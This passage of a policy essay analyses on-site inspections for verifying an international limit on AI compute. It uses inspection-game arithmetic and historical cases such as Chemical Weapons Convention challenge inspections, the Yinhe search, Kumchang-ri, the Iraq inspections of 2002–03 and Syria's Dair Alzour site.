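Lowering the trigger is an alternative to random visits, but it works only if the looser flags still mark disguised facilities more often than innocent sites. Suppose they mark 20% of innocent sites and 30% of the disguised facilities. The requesting state could then reach a 20% detection probability with about 296 visits, compared with 358 for the mixed system. If the looser flags marked only 20% of the disguised facilities, they would be no better than choosing sites at random, and the state would need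 444 visits. A lower trigger may be worth using even if it catches nobody, because it forces violators to build smaller or better hidden sites.

Random inspections need not give every site the same chance of a visit. A site that could hold ten times as many chips may offer a larger gain from cheating and therefore need more frequent visits. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the IAEA's work, examines how to divide inspection effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each additional unit of effort improves detection more than the last, but spread the effort over both if each unit adds less than the last.

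The same reasoning could apply to buildings. Suppose a quick tour detects hidden AI chips 30% of the time, and a full search takes twice the effort but detects them 90% of the time. Inspectors who can manage only one full search could instead tour two buildings, which would give them a 30% chance of detecting a violation in either. They would do better to pick one of the two by coin toss and search it fully, which raises the chance to 45%.

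The lottery should also include buildings that inspectors have already visited. Otherwise a clean finding would tell the state where to move its chips.

### Decoys and false accusations

A state can defeat a quota of visits without getting better at hiding violations. Suppose the flags still mark 80% of violations and the agreement permits 28 visits a year, just enough for deterrence. The inspected state then puts cooling units and generators on 100 ordinary warehouses. This doubles the list of flagged sites, so 28 visits to sites chosen at random from the list give only a 10% chance of catching a given violation. The requesting state would need 56 visits to restore the original 20% chance. Dresher's warning about tampering applies here, although the warehouses break no rule unless the agreement forbids decoys.

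An agreement could exempt visits to fake data centers from the inspection quota. It would be harder to exempt visits to real cryptocurrency mines, which use up inspections even if nobody built them as decoys. The parties could install power meters at registered mines and take those mines off the list of suspicious sites. But a mine is also a good place to hide AI chips, so registered mines should still be subject to random inspection.

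False accusations are more dangerous than wasted visits. When deterrence succeeds, every reported violation is false because there are no real violations to find. If inspectors wrongly report a violation at 1% of innocent sites, 358 visits to such sites produce an average of 3.6 false reports, with a 97% chance of at least one.

If any such report brought the full penalty, a state would expect punishment even if it complied. Let φ be the probability of a wrongful penalty, and suppose that the state can suffer the penalty only once and that a wrongful accusation leaves its hidden facility running. Cheating then doesn't pay if

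$$P\ge\frac{b}{b+(1-\varphi)L}.$$

With φ at 97%, the required detection probability rises from 20% to about 90%. Making accusations easier eventually weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on accepting honest compliance as well as catching violations. This is also true in Weissenberger's model.

The 1% rate may be too pessimistic for random visits, since inspectors are unlikely to mistake a cold store for a data center. Requiring a second team to confirm each report would cut the chance of a wrongful penalty to about 4% if the two teams' errors were independent. It would also raise the number of random visits from 258 to 310, because both teams would have to recognize a real violation. The errors might not be independent, since an unusual building could confuse both teams in the same way.

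Repeated false reports could also lead other governments to ignore the inspectors' reports. If governments acted on only half of all reports, inspectors would need a 40% detection probability to deter cheating. That would take 727 random visits, which would produce more false reports. Little of the published work on inspection games appears to address this loss of credibility, though *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that announced procedures can secure compliance even when false alarms are possible.

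Clean findings should do less damage, but governments may misread them. Even if the original flags worked as intended, the first 50 visits would have about a 42% chance of catching neither of the two hidden facilities. A critic could cite that record as proof that the flags were worthless. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how many clean findings they expect.

### Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

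More visits make cheating riskier, but they also expose more of the inspected state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, a deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, and it must not give the monitoring state so much military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If τ is the probability that monitoring detects cheating, a deal is possible only when

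$$\tau_{\min}\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}.$$

The lower limit plays the same role as the 20% in the deterrence condition. The upper limit depends on what else inspectors would learn. If a state would feel unsafe with any monitoring that detected more than 15% of violations, no deal could deter cheating, even if both sides wanted one. Coe and Vaynman find that without the upper limit, a deal is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is, because the monitored state can allow more monitoring.

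Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein. To verify that the programs had ended, inspectors would have had to learn how his guards worked, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that war would have been avoided without this conflict between transparency and security. The evidence can't establish that, because the two governments had other reasons to distrust each other.

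The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how negotiators can ease the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The later design limited access to production sites and used a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. It is hard to say how much of the agreement came from better procedures and how much from Soviet leaders wanting a deal.

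A two-stage design should help in a similar way. In the first stage, the requesting state learns little beyond what its satellites and spies could already collect, and accurate flags keep the number of visits low. The limits on large warships between the world wars are an encouraging precedent. These ships took years to build in open shipyards, and governments limited them without inspections. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. A very large data center is more like the warship, while a few hundred chips in an office building are closer to the aircraft factory.

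Coe and Vaynman mention that another way to avoid the aircraft problem is to ban the civilian version too. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on all large data centers, which would mean losing valuable civilian computing.

A state that adapts will tend to move violations to places where inspections most threaten its security. If inspectors can enter commercial data centers but not military bases, a cheating state will put its chips on a base. The overall detection probability may still look high, but the state faces only the probability at the site it chose. To deter it, inspectors must make hiding chips risky enough at every kind of site, including those where a visit might reveal the position of air defenses or the layout of a command center.

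Random selection prevents the requesting state from using its suspicions as an excuse to pick the most secret buildings. It also sends inspectors to many more sites. The best approach would probably combine broad random selection with very narrow measurements, such as how much power reaches a closed room.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes much further, suggesting that inspectors might direct a company's own AI agents to search its data for violations. This could make detection much more likely, but it might also expose algorithms, security flaws and military contracts. A company's own government might accept such a search, but a rival would probably refuse it.

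Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams.

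## Why has no state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

A third party, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any of the Convention's 193 member states can ask it to inspect a suspicious site in any other, which is called a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997.

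That was in July 2025, and no public record from 2026 appears to show a first request. The OPCW's Executive Council discussed accusations against Russia and Sudan in March 2026, but the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) mentions only requests for clarification. A challenge inspection would also be hard to keep secret for long, because the OPCW must send the final report to every member.

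### From the request to the report

Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives each member the right to request an inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the detailed rules. Both are published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

A member state can, on its own, request an inspection of any location on another member's territory or under that member's control. The request must give the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the name of an observer, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow later. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarizes a workshop where 28 experts went through the procedure step by step. He notes that the treaty requires only a "concern"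 about a violation and sets no standard of evidence.

Article IX encourages states to ask for an explanation before requesting an inspection, and gives the accused state ten days to reply. Tucker points out that this step is optional. Many governments would take offense if an accuser skipped it, but asking first may give a violator time to remove the evidence.

A state sends its request to the Director-General and the 41-member Executive Council. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The requesting and inspected states may not vote, but 31 votes are still needed. If both sit on the Council, the inspection therefore can't be stopped if at least nine of the other 39 members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. Tucker thinks the Council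 is extremely unlikely to block an inspection.

The table shows the latest times the treaty allows at an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, which is usually an airport:

| Hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see |
| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
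| 12 | The inspected state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The inspected state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | The inspectors have reached the perimeter and can monitor the exits themselves |
| 108 | Negotiations over the perimeter have ended and the inspectors have access to the site |
| 192 | The inspection, which may last 84 hours, has ended unless the inspected state agreed to extend it |

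At an undeclared site, a state that used every deadline could keep inspectors out for five days (120 hours) after learning which site they wanted to see. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors would get in within about 27 hours of landing, because the state must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing there can last no more than three. Access is therefore slowest at undeclared sites, where a violator has the most reason to hide something.

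Exit monitoring makes up for only part of the delay. With the minimum notice, the inspected state has 24 hours before it must start recording departing vehicles, and another 24 before the inspectors must be at the perimeter. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers the inspected state's own monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors arrive, they can photograph and examine departing trucks, but they cannot search people or private cars. In a trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

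An AI agreement would need a faster timetable, because under the Convention's, the 50 workers in the earlier example could clear a building of AI chips before the inspected state had to record any trucks leaving.

Much of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. The inspected state may propose a different perimeter, as long as it includes the whole requested one. Tucker suggests that a state might propose a larger area to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building while they monitor the exits, or to have more places to hide whatever it has moved. Inspectors lose time if they object, but accepting the larger area may leave them too much ground to search.

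Inside the site, managed access lets the inspected state hide papers and equipment, as it might in a data center, and restrict the chemical analysis. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. The state may also let the inspectors choose a limited number of rooms to enter. In the workshop's fictional scenario, they can enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If the evidence is in one room, they have a two-in-three chance of missing it. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that a team could realistically collect and analyze only five to seven samples on site.

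The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning, show the inspected state a draft within 20 days and finish the final version within 30 days. They report what they found and how much access they had. The Executive Council then decides whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection.

### What accusers did instead

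By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Iran had denied it. In January of that year John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such disputes. But the United States never requested one.

Cuba accused the United States of violating the Convention at the US military base in Guantanamo Bay, which is on Cuban territory but under US control. The treaty covers such places, but Cuba did not request an inspection either. Tucker gives no details of the accusation, so the case is weak evidence for any explanation.

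Much more is known about Syria, which joined the Convention in September 2013. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. The OPCW already had several ways to investigate. One mission looked into reported attacks, another team assessed Syria's declarations, and in 2016 the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections of the Barzah research center near Damascus.

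Syria had far more warning of those inspections than it would have had of a challenge inspection. In January 2017 the OPCW gave ten days' notice of its first visit to Barzah. Syria postponed the visit, citing security concerns, and the inspectors did not get in until late February, more than five weeks after the notice. They did not inspect every area. According to the OPCW's last report before the 2018 strikes, inspectors had found no listed chemicals in the samples and no activities that broke the Convention in two inspections, the second in November 2017.

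On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and the United Kingdom fired more than 100 missiles at Barzah and two other sites. Greengarden argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they had enough intelligence to choose targets.

The OPCW continued its own investigations. In April 2020 it blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017, and its members called on Syria to declare the facilities involved, according to *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The members suspended some of Syria's membership rights in April 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

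By then Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, and the new authorities were helping the inspectors. OPCW (2026) reported that in January 2026 a team visited a military base with undeclared items, some of which could count as chemical weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that dozens of chemical munitions were found in May at other sites.

Many of the accusations against Russia concern poisonings. After the attacks on the former double agent Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, the OPCW confirmed the use of a Novichok nerve agent through technical assistance visits. In these visits, a state invites OPCW experts to help with an investigation, for example by analyzing samples. Russia also asked the OPCW to investigate Navalny's poisoning. According to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean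 on chemical weapons*, the Director-General said the visit to Russia did not take place because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. In February 2026 the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in the skin of certain frogs. On March 5 they used Article IX to ask Russia for clarification through the Executive Council. Russia replied on March 13 (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026), within the ten-day deadline.

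The matter remained unsettled, and OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France wrote to the Council again exactly 60 days after the original request. The timing may be a coincidence, but Article IX lets a state seek a special session of all members after 60 days without a resolution. In October, the United Kingdom was still accusing Russia in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

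In *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, calls for inspections of suspected weapons facilities in Russia. She also notes that US law could require new sanctions.

Accusations about the war in Ukraine have taken a similar course. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that three technical assistance visits found riot control agents, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples Ukraine provided. FDD (2025) treats earlier findings as confirmation that Russia used these agents, but identifying a chemical doesn't show who released it. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that Russia expected a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

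Smaller states have also asked questions without requesting a challenge inspection. Mauritania, Chad and Benin used Article IX to seek clarification from Sudan in 2025. More than a year later, the United Kingdom was still asking Sudan to complete its national investigation.

### Which explanations fit these cases?

The main reason is that states have had other methods available, though no single explanation fits every case. The OPCW gives this reason too, noting that members have requested other kinds of missions in response to recent threats. Experts could examine Skripal and Navalny, or samples from Ukraine, without entering Russia. A challenge inspection would have needed a specific site, and finding a poison in someone's blood does not reveal where it was made. In Syria, the OPCW already had people in the country.

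The availability of other methods does much less to explain why no state requested a challenge inspection in Iran. Iran was accused of having a weapons program rather than of carrying out an attack with known victims, and the accusation remained unresolved. An undeclared AI facility would present the same difficulty, because a secret training run would leave no victims whose blood a friendly country could test. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore have fewer alternatives to entering the building.

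Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead claim that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. They say this in a single sentence and name no cases. Syria seems the best fit, since Russia consistently supported Assad. But Russia could not have vetoed an inspection, because stopping one takes 31 votes. It might have tried to prevent any punishment afterwards, or put pressure on the requesting state. Still, the United States was willing to bomb Syria, which risked a much more serious confrontation with Russia than an inspection request would have. Russian support also did not prevent the inspections at Barzah or the suspension of Syria's rights.

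The explanation works better if it includes great powers as well as their clients. Cuba may have expected the United States to ignore a request or punish Cuba for making it, and European governments may expect the same of Russia. But the explanation does not show why the United States, which is much stronger than Iran, did not request an inspection there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want certain anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. That could help even if they are wrong about the role of patrons, because no government would have staked its reputation on what the inspectors found.

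Protecting intelligence sources is a plausible reason for US restraint toward Iran. The requesting state doesn't have to name its sources, but Tucker expects information shared with the Executive Council to leak, and the choice of building could reveal what the state knows. Inspectors also need precise information to know what to look for. This explanation fits Syria poorly, because missile strikes reveal which buildings a government suspects at least as clearly as inspections do. It also fits the epibatidine case poorly, because the five European governments published their main finding themselves.

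Fear of a clean finding may matter more. The inspection threshold calculated earlier gave a clean finding no value. For a government that has publicly accused another, its value may be negative, because other governments may treat it as an acquittal. Suppose that exposing a violation is worth G to the accuser and a clean finding costs it E. With p as the probability of a violation and d as the detection rate, and leaving aside false alarms and the cost of the visit, the request is worthwhile if

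$$pdG>(1-pd)E,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{G}{E}>\frac{1-pd}{pd}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accuser is 90% sure of a violation, but five days' warning leaves inspectors only a 40% chance of detecting it. The accuser then has a 36% chance of being proved right and a 64% chance of a clean finding, so G has to be almost 1.8 times E for a request to be worthwhile. After a clean finding, the probability of a violation is still 84%, but the accuser would have to explain that to a public that has just heard the inspectors found nothing.

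More certainty would hardly improve the odds. Even if the accuser knew that a violation had occurred, it would face a 60% chance of a clean finding. Faster access would help much more. If inspectors could detect the violation 80% of the time, a government that was 90% sure would have a 72% chance of success, and G could be less than half of E. Giving a violator time to remove the evidence therefore also increases the accuser's risk of embarrassment from a clean finding.

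Inspectors' clean findings at the Barzah center in Syria weakened the case for bombing it but did not prevent the strikes. Greengarden cites the findings to question why the coalition bombed the center, although he also suspects that Syria used its five weeks' warning to hide chlorine. There is little direct evidence that fear of a clean finding has stopped a state from requesting a challenge inspection, but governments would have good reason not to admit this.

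The workshop's participants expected a violator to refuse access rather than let inspectors find filled chemical munitions, because refusal would do it less political damage. At best, inspectors might find suspicious discrepancies, which Tucker calls a "whiff of cordite". The participants advised requesting states to say from the outset that they wanted to clarify a suspicion, not to catch a violator in the act. This would lower E by making a clean finding less of a defeat, but a government that had already made a confident public accusation could not easily present its request that way.

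Tucker also mentions the fear that the inspected state might retaliate with a request of its own. Trial inspections suggest why governments might want to avoid that. During one in Britain, the person playing the requesting state's observer had instructions to gather intelligence. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding information. Tucker reports that briefings at US military sites were among the least informative in any trial. The US Defense Department also regarded the 108-hour limit as an absolute right to delay access. A government that guards its own sites so closely has a reason not to provoke an inspection in return. But Iran could have requested an inspection in the United States without waiting for the United States to go first.

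The most optimistic explanation is that the possibility of an inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, which nobody would necessarily know. But deterrence cannot explain why governments that believed a violation had occurred did not request an inspection. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks. The munitions found in Syria also show that at least one member kept undeclared weapons despite the threat of inspection.

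### Has disuse weakened the right to inspect?

When Tucker's workshop met, the Convention was only five years old, but some officials and analysts already feared that challenge inspections would lose all political credibility unless a state used them soon. Most of the years without a request came after that warning. The participants agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the Convention but thought it was already too late to present them as a normal part of it.

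The participants noticed that the long wait had also led people to assume that the first challenge inspection should expose a clear violation. That assumption raises E in the formula, the harm from a clean finding, and so makes another year without a request more likely. One remedy would be to request an inspection simply to show that the right still works, but the participants rejected requests without a real basis, warning that they could damage the Convention as much as disuse.

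The right to request a challenge inspection still seems usable. It does not expire, and the Executive Council still needs 31 votes to block a request. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the OPCW also trained 11 new inspectors to carry out both routine and challenge inspections. In December 2024, 16 people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. In May 2025, 13 inspectors trained in Slovakia with live chemical agents, practicing reconnaissance, sampling and evidence handling in scenarios that included challenge inspections.

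Real missions have probably taught the inspectors even more. Over the past decade the OPCW has worked in Syria, Ukraine, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom, and has created an Office of Special Missions to organize such work. Its staff are likely to be better prepared for a challenge inspection than they were in 2002. But the host governments cooperated, at least formally, so the missions gave inspectors less practice in dealing with a state that disputes the perimeter and takes all the time the treaty allows.

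Many member states are also less prepared than the OPCW. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, although the Convention requires it, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use (some states may be in both groups). The Director-General warned that such gaps could seriously affect the OPCW's ability to respond quickly.

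Going so long without a challenge inspection seems to have weakened governments' willingness to request one more than the OPCW's ability to carry one out. That reluctance may have done harm in Syria, though it's unclear how much. Syria's undeclared munitions stayed hidden until a new government helped inspectors search for them. An earlier challenge inspection might have missed them, since the requesting state would have had to name the right site. But because no state requested one, Assad's government never had to choose between opening a suspected site at short notice and openly refusing.

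## What happened when suspicions about a site led to a demand for access?

Several governments have had to make that choice outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each of the six cases below began when a state or an international body suspected that a site, or in one case a ship, held something forbidden. None involves AI chips, but the accusers and the accused faced much the same problems as A and B would.

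### The Yinhe: 600 containers and no chemicals

In late July 1993, US intelligence agencies learned that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was about to leave Shanghai on a voyage ending in Iran. They believed it carried ingredients for chemical weapons. An American diplomat recalled that officials considered this "solid gold intelligence" (oral history excerpted in van Heijst, 2018). The intelligence reached the White House in the president's daily briefing, and national security adviser Tony Lake insisted on acting.

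The United States named the chemicals thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. But the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so it gave the United States no right to demand a search. China angrily denied the accusation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American planes and warships followed the Yinhe in and around the Persian Gulf while diplomats spent days trying to persuade Gulf states to let it dock.

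The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) reported that by August 24 the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were close to an agreement under which the ship would dock at the Saudi port of Dammam and Saudi officials would direct the search. On September 2 the State Department said that inspectors had found nothing but needed several more days. China was already announcing that the search had proved it right, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Two days later the State Department conceded that the inspectors had found no evidence of the chemicals.

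China demanded an apology for American "bullying", while the United States called the affair "unfortunate". An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1993) said there was no reason to doubt the result, because American observers were present while Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched all 600 containers.

The search could settle the matter because the accusation was specific. The United States had named one ship and two chemicals, and the inspectors checked every container, so they could not miss the cargo by sampling the wrong containers. The crew could in theory have disposed of the chemicals on the way, but that would have been harder with warships nearby.

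The case also shows how an inspection threshold can fail. Officials who think their intelligence is "solid gold" will estimate the probability of a violation at close to 100%, which will exceed almost any threshold. A rule for ordering inspections therefore needs a check on that estimate as well as on the costs.

### Kumchang-ri: an empty tunnel and its price

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. Such a site could have violated the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium program in return for energy aid. At talks that December, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

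The two sides reached an agreement in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States promised a pilot project to help it grow potatoes. US officials later said that North Korea saw the project partly as compensation for allowing the inspection.

It is less clear whether the United States also gave food aid in exchange for access. It insisted that its large shipments were purely humanitarian. The Arms Control Association described press reports of a confidential document promising 500,000 tons of food for access, after North Korea had asked for a million. NTI says that North Korea received 600,000 tons after the visit, worth about $300 million, the same as the original fee. But the United States had also pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, before North Korea agreed to allow access, so much of this food might have come anyway.

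About five months after the December talks, fourteen Americans examined the site from May 20 to 22, 1999, according to the State Department's statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large, empty tunnel complex. The excavation was almost finished, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, according to a summary of the US findings by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). NTI says the inspectors concluded that the site was not nuclear-related.

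North Korea's state news agency said the visit had put the United States "in an embarrassing position", the Acronym Institute reported. The State Department (2000) reported that the Americans returned in May 2000 and found the site unchanged. Critics objected that North Korea could still convert the site to nuclear use.

Five months is enough time to remove almost any equipment, but the clean finding was still fairly convincing because the tunnels were unfinished. A state would have trouble turning a completed nuclear plant back into bare rock. The inspectors could not tell what North Korea had planned to put in the tunnels, so a second visit was sensible. Inspectors who find an empty building with a very large power supply could likewise return a year later to see whether AI chips have arrived.

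However, paying for access sets a bad precedent. A state that can earn $300 million by letting inspectors into an empty tunnel has a reason to dig another. An AI agreement that paid for each visit would similarly encourage states to build decoys.

### Iraq: 968 inspections and a war

In Iraq, the suspicion covered the whole country. In November 2002, the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in Resolution 1441. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, Iraq had not adequately accounted for its banned weapons programs or convinced inspectors that it had destroyed its weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies also named particular sites for the inspectors to visit.

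The demand for access came with a threat of war, and Iraq largely complied. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (2003) contrasted the "unfettered access" with inspectors' experience in the early 1990s. Hans Blix led the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. He told the Security Council in February 2003 that his teams gave no notice of their visits and almost always got in promptly. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. On March 7, UNMOVIC again reported relatively few problems with access. However, the inspectors had been out of the country for four years before they returned.

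UNMOVIC and IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq from November 27, 2002, to March 18, 2003. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA, which looked for nuclear weapons work, carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together they carried out 968 inspections in 16 weeks, or almost nine a day. In the invented example of random inspections, it took 358 visits to deter violations. Iraq shows that inspectors can carry out far more than that if they have the staff and the host has a strong reason to let them in.

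On February 14 Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found no banned weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared and destroyed, according to PBS (2003). He also said that one intelligence tip had led inspectors to documents about uranium enrichment in a private home. Other tips had led to sites with nothing forbidden, though some held conventional munitions.

By the end, inspectors had found some undeclared activity, but not enough to convince most members of the Security Council that force was necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). US and British forces attacked Iraq anyway on March 19, the day after the inspectors left. The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons either.

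One reason is that the Security Council required Iraq to explain what had happened to its old weapons, and inspectors could not learn that from an empty warehouse, however many times they visited. In its report of May 30, 2003, UNMOVIC wrote that neither the inspections nor Iraq's declarations and documents had shortened the long list of unresolved issues.

The accusers also had an explanation for inspections that found nothing. On February 5, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence to the Security Council that Iraq had cleaned up sites before inspectors arrived. Blix replied that the evidence could be interpreted differently. The disagreement matters because a clean finding means little to someone who thinks the inspectors were bound to miss the weapons. Suppose a government is 95% sure that a country has banned weapons. If it thinks the inspections had a 90% chance of finding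 them, a clean result should lower its confidence to 66%. If it thinks they had only a 30% chance, the same result should lower its confidence only to 93%.

The United States and Britain might have gone to war whatever the inspectors found, since governments can want a war for reasons that inspectors cannot address. The inspections still had some effect, because they gave the other members of the Security Council grounds to withhold their support.

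### North Korea refuses a special inspection

Blix had faced an outright refusal ten years earlier, as head of the IAEA. Under its standard agreements with states, the agency can request a special inspection when routine inspections don't give it enough information to verify what a state has declared. A special inspection may cover places the state never declared, which makes it the nuclear counterpart of a challenge inspection. The main difference is that the agency, rather than another state, requests it.

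Two unrelated signs had made the IAEA suspicious of North Korea. The first came from samples its inspectors had collected during a routine inspection. The analysis did not match North Korea's declaration and suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA. The second came from US satellite images of two buildings missing from the declaration. The buildings looked like stores for nuclear waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage, according to a historical account on a United Nations website. By measuring the waste, the agency could have estimated how much plutonium North Korea had made.

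In Blix's account, published by the IAEA, the agency first asked for an informal visit because that would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection, which it had never used for an undeclared site. It got no positive response. On January 9, 1993, it raised its right to a special inspection, and later that month it sent a mission to Pyongyang to explain what was at stake. Blix made the formal request on February 9.

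North Korea offered to go on discussing the inconsistencies but refused access to the two buildings on the grounds that they were military. The IAEA's Board of Governors called on it to cooperate on February 25 and again on March 18, according to the IAEA. Between the two resolutions, on March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No state had done so before. (It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect.)

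The inspectors therefore found nothing at the two buildings. But the Board did not need to know what was in them to conclude, on April 1, that North Korea was violating its agreement and that the agency could not verify that the country had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records both conclusions.

The matter then went to the Security Council. As the United States discussed sanctions, North Korea warned that it would treat them as an act of war. A deal in February 1994 let inspectors into seven declared sites but not the two suspicious ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites*, this put the dispute back where it had been a year before. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

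The tests show how little the IAEA gained from a right of access that it couldn't enforce, although they don't prove that the buildings held waste, since North Korea made more plutonium in the meantime. The IAEA had good evidence, the support of its Board and a clear legal basis, but North Korea still kept the buildings closed.

### Dair Alzour: one visit, then sixteen years of waiting

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. On June 2, 2008, the IAEA told its Board that it had received information that the building was allegedly an unfinished nuclear reactor. Later reports added that North Korea had helped build it and that three other locations in Syria were connected to it. Syria said the building was a military site with no nuclear purpose.

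Inspectors visited that same month, which was far too late. By the end of October 2007, Syria had removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left and buried the remains. Syria was not the only cause of the delay, the longest part of which was between the first intelligence and the first call to the inspectors. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that governments had not shared their information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

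The samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA considered this unlikely because of their shape and where they were found. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, which a reactor of the alleged type would need. However, the graphite particles were too small for a purity test, and the steel had other uses.

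Some of the best evidence came from the plumbing. Syria said that pumps at the site supplied a water treatment plant five kilometers away, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing. Pipes ran from the river to the destroyed building and back, with enough capacity to remove 25 MW of heat. This is the part of the case most comparable to a data center, since about 25,000 H100s give off the same amount of heat. Inspectors could similarly ask why a supposed warehouse needs so much cooling.

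The IAEA then asked for documents, access to the debris and visits to the three other locations. Syria replied that these were military matters and that it had no duty to say more. The agency pointed out that its agreement with Syria made no exception for military sites, and it repeatedly offered arrangements to protect Syrian secrets. In October 2011 Syria offered a conditional second visit to the bombed site but refused to discuss the other three. The agency rejected the offer, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2012).

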